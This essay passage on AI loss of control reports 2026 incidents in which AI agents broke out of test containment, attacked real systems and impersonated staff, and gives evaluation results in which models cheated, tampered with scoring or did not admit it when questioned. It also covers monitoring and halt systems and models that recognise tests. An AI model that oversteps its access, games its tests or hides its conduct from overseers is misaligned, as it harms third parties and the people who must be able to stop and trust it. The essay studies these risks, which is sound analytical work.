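On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour they had ended every run. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The delay before anyone noticed is the problem Wiener had described with machines that work faster than people check them.

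The test conditions explain part of the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though agents also overstepped when properly instructed. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed its targets were real. In October, AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Pinker's argument does not account for a system that can recognise an action as harmful and still take it.

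OpenAI had another escape on 20 September. A research model working on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. TechSpot's account does not suggest that the model caused the failure.

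OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, included the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It planned to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

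Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in October in which agents in an evaluation run by another company probed the research group's website and impersonated staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

### How often models cheat

The incidents don't show how common such behaviour is. In July 2026 AISI checked whether five leading models would break the rules of its hacking tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most did not admit it when questioned.

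Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives rates for 20 models. Its researchers put each model through 25 scenarios several times and counted the runs in which it cheated, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary it should have respected. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
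| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A careless employee might do the same, and it is a long way from an attempt to escape human control. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports an argument for taking it seriously, that the same habits would do more damage where more is at stake. Anthropic's research gives this argument some support. In August the company reported that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

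At the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent of tasks, an agent has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks. Real work may offer fewer opportunities to gain by cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the true figure could be much lower.

The table is also evidence that cheating does not simply increase with ability. The most capable models listed, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, cheat least, while the cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold. Developers evidently have considerable influence over how often their models cheat, at least in tests.

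### Halts, delays and investigations

OpenAI has since built a system for stopping its models. According to *Control Room*, a paper from the company, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself breaks down. This addresses the failure of 20 September, but people still have to decide to intervene.

In August OpenAI had set itself a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour before the 35 seconds began. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which sets out these rules, puts the cost of monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing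 power it covers. A company that bears this cost is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't.

OpenAI also ended internet access for its most advanced models during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI wants developers to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it, but acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that making this documentation as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

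In September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. This is fairly good evidence that a company can reject a model and release a better-behaved one within weeks, though only as far as its tests can detect the difference.

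Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). He wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which would mean that one company can slow itself down without slowing the field much.

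Governments have done less so far. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would let the Commission regulate the models companies sell but not the tests in which these incidents happened.

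### Why the incidents do not settle the question

Bostrom's prediction that capable systems would get around restrictions as a means to some other goal *held*. The agents broke into real systems to get test answers, and they did not need to be given a desire for power to do so. His more serious prediction, that such a system would keep people from regaining control, is *undecided*. In the incidents described here, people eventually found out and stopped the agents. They could have stopped them hours or days earlier, but did not know that they needed to.

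The known incidents don't show that people will always manage to stop AI systems that act outside their instructions, because they are only the incidents somebody found. A model that was better at hiding its actions would leave fewer to find. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases. AISI wrote that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

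The evidence does not fully support the pessimists either. Evaluators had removed safeguards and sometimes set tasks that seemed impossible, so the agents' behaviour is a poor guide to ordinary use. Breaking out of a test is also much easier than surviving a determined effort by companies and governments to shut a system down. Pinker was right that a machine needs people to run its computers, but people have willingly connected those computers to the internet.

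More testing may not settle the matter, because of the treacherous turn. When AISI replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. If a deceptive model would pass a test as often as an honest one, a pass is not evidence that the model is honest, and it is not evidence of a coming treacherous turn either. Researchers would need tests that a model can't tell from real use, or reliable ways to inspect its internal workings, and they have only partial versions of both.

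Experts disagreed about the risk of losing control of AI before these incidents, and the incidents do not settle the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly improbable but severe enough to prepare for. The report concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

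In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. An inability to control AI is only one way the outcome could come about, so it can't be more probable than the outcome itself. The answers show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but they depend too much on the wording of the question to be a reliable estimate of its size.

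## Dependence on AI models since 2022

The AI agents that broke into other computers in 2026 did something their makers had not wanted. People could also lose influence by handing over too much work to AI systems that do exactly as they are told. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, companies and hospitals have built AI models into their daily routines, and some researchers think this could end in a permanent loss of control.

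### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI trying to seize power. Reduced to its premises, the argument is this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
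3. AI could do most of this work better or more cheaply, so institutions would need people less.
4. Companies and countries that kept people in charge anyway would lose to those that did not.
5. Losses in one area would spread to others, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence laws and opinion.
6. People could therefore end up with no real influence over what happens to them, and might even struggle to feed themselves.

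The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because she has a job too. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income. If machines did the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what she wants.

For governments, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to tax their citizens or listen to them. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one. Institutions can apparently survive after some of the need that helped create them has gone, although Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and AI might change that as well. Being needed does not guarantee good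 treatment, since American planters needed the work of the people they enslaved, but the premise is only that being needed helps.

The fourth premise holds only in some markets. Suppose two manufacturers each sell £100 million of goods a year. Each spends £95 million running its business with AI, and one spends another £3 million on people who review the AI's decisions. The firm without reviewers can cut its prices by 3 per cent and still make £2 million. If the firm with reviewers matches those prices, it loses £1 million.

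But employing the reviewers saves the firm money if they prevent more than £3 million of mistakes a year, and a law requiring both firms to employ reviewers would remove the disadvantage. The premise is most plausible when the mistakes hurt someone other than the firm, or when the competitors are countries, because no government can pass a law that binds its rivals.

The fifth premise is the most original, because it explains why an obvious remedy might fail. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could still buy coffee, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The paper suggests other measures, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and tracking AI's share of the economy. It treats limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, since the more money a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody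 has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

This argument improves on Kaczynski's argument about drifting into dependence, which did not explain why a society run by machines would stop serving people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while institutions still needed people for much of their work, the third premise would fail. Melman's question about who makes the decisions also applies. The machines would have human owners for a long time, so most people might lose power to those owners well before anyone lost it to AI.

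### How fast AI is spreading

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. Researchers invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The later stages are slow, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

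In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's effects would be gradual even if the technology improved quickly. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. They also argued that AI does good or harm only when people use it, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene. Asked what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025".

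According to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, which produces text or images, by late 2024. It had spread at work as fast as the personal computer did. But most people used it only a little. In his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan put its share of working hours at 0.5 to 3.5 per cent, or an average of 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week across all workers.

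The best recent evidence comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who ran four surveys of about 5,000 American adults each between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers which of their main tasks they regularly used AI for.

| Share of workers using generative AI | Occupations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | Four in five | Two in five |
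| More than 70% | One in six | None |

Bick and colleagues call this "widespread but shallow". Clerical workers used AI less than researchers had predicted from the nature of their work, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, the kind of obstacle Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But experienced users relied on AI for more tasks than beginners did, so use will probably deepen. The surveys also cover only AI that workers know they are using, so they miss models that run inside other software. They don't show how much anyone would lose by stopping.

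AI companies are a clear exception to the slow pace. Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was more cautious. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. He still doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

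Their prediction about decades is *undecided*, though adoption outside the AI companies fits it so far. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that AI's effects may well be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. I also think slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden takeover but hardly any evidence against gradual disempowerment, because extra time helps only if people use it to keep their alternatives open. The payroll director took twenty years to become dependent on her computer, and Weizenbaum's banks had years to choose another way of handling cheques.

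### Doctors who found less without AI

One alternative to AI is a person who can still do the work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without the software after getting used to it.

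*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a retrospective study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before their centres introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, though the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

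The comparison was not randomised, so something other than lost skill, such as the season or a different mix of patients, may explain the drop. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, and tired doctors may miss more adenomas. Doctors using AI in that period found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. This suggests that at least part of the decline had a cause other than lost skill.

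The review's search found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill through AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that beginners who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study compared only six doctors. AI may teach beginners what to look for and make experts less attentive, though neither study is large enough to establish this.

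Doctors might be losing skill by using the software, and its benefit is also uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, reports that randomised trials led doctors to expect the software to find more growths, but that later studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

If the Polish result reflects lost skill, it counts against Winner's idea of practising without the machine. The doctors still averaged about 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period, far more practice than the payroll clerks would get from one month a year. The result gives some support to Forster's prediction that people would lose the skills a machine replaced, but it comes from one study and has several other possible explanations.

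### The return and removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model's behavior, while others had treated it as a companion and wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. He later said that suddenly removing a model people depended on had been a mistake.

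OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them campaigned to keep it. Users' attachment to the model had made it harder to remove, but delayed the removal by only six months. The removal did not show whether these people could manage without AI, because OpenAI offered them a newer model instead.

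### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download them. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Taking the original file off the internet doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a business can keep using a downloaded model even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions.

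Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on whose control one means. A business with its own copy is safe from the kind of surprise that GPT-4o's users had. But the developer can no longer correct a dangerous fault in every copy, and a government that bans the model can't easily find all the copies. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. For one recent Chinese model, this would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

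That figure comes from a report published on 20 November 2026 by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees. Many American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accused China of trying to get these companies "addicted". The report itself quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In the economists' terms, this means selling cheaply now and relying on switching costs later.

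*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's warning that if Chinese models became established, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen based this on the removal of Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks. Their foreword says only that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

Evidence from the companies supports the lower estimate. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told investigators that it would need six months to replace one of them, which was part of a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The rental platform Airbnb uses a Chinese model to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, which shows heavy use but not how hard it would be to switch to another model.

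The chairmen argue more convincingly that downloaded models are hard to trace. People can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product, so a customer may not know it is there. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised it. Because a government can't order the removal of models that nobody has listed, the chairmen want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials" naming the models inside each product. This would help American companies change suppliers but would not make them less dependent on AI.

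### Should people hand over decisions?

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should permanently hand some decisions to machines. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how common the view is.

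The report also cited public statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. People who hold this view often argue by analogy that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it is hard to justify letting people drive. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

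Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that such an expectation was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them welcomed it. Like many of the older predictions, the dispute mixes a forecast with a recommendation.

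Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug. He added that it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself, and accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not address his earlier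 remarks.

Those remarks are mostly compatible with his reply, because a machine that makes a medical decision isn't governing anybody. His rivals' statements are closer to his than they sound, since their companies also sell AI agents that take over tasks.

But Amodei's distinction does not rebut the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence as they hand over one task after another. Suppose a tax office uses AI to flag suspicious returns. Later the AI chooses whom to audit. Eventually it drafts the rules for choosing, and a minister signs them because nobody on her staff can improve on them. Officials could describe each step as a task, and parliament would still formally be in charge. Amodei would presumably object to the last step, but it is unclear from his distinction whether he should already have objected to the second.
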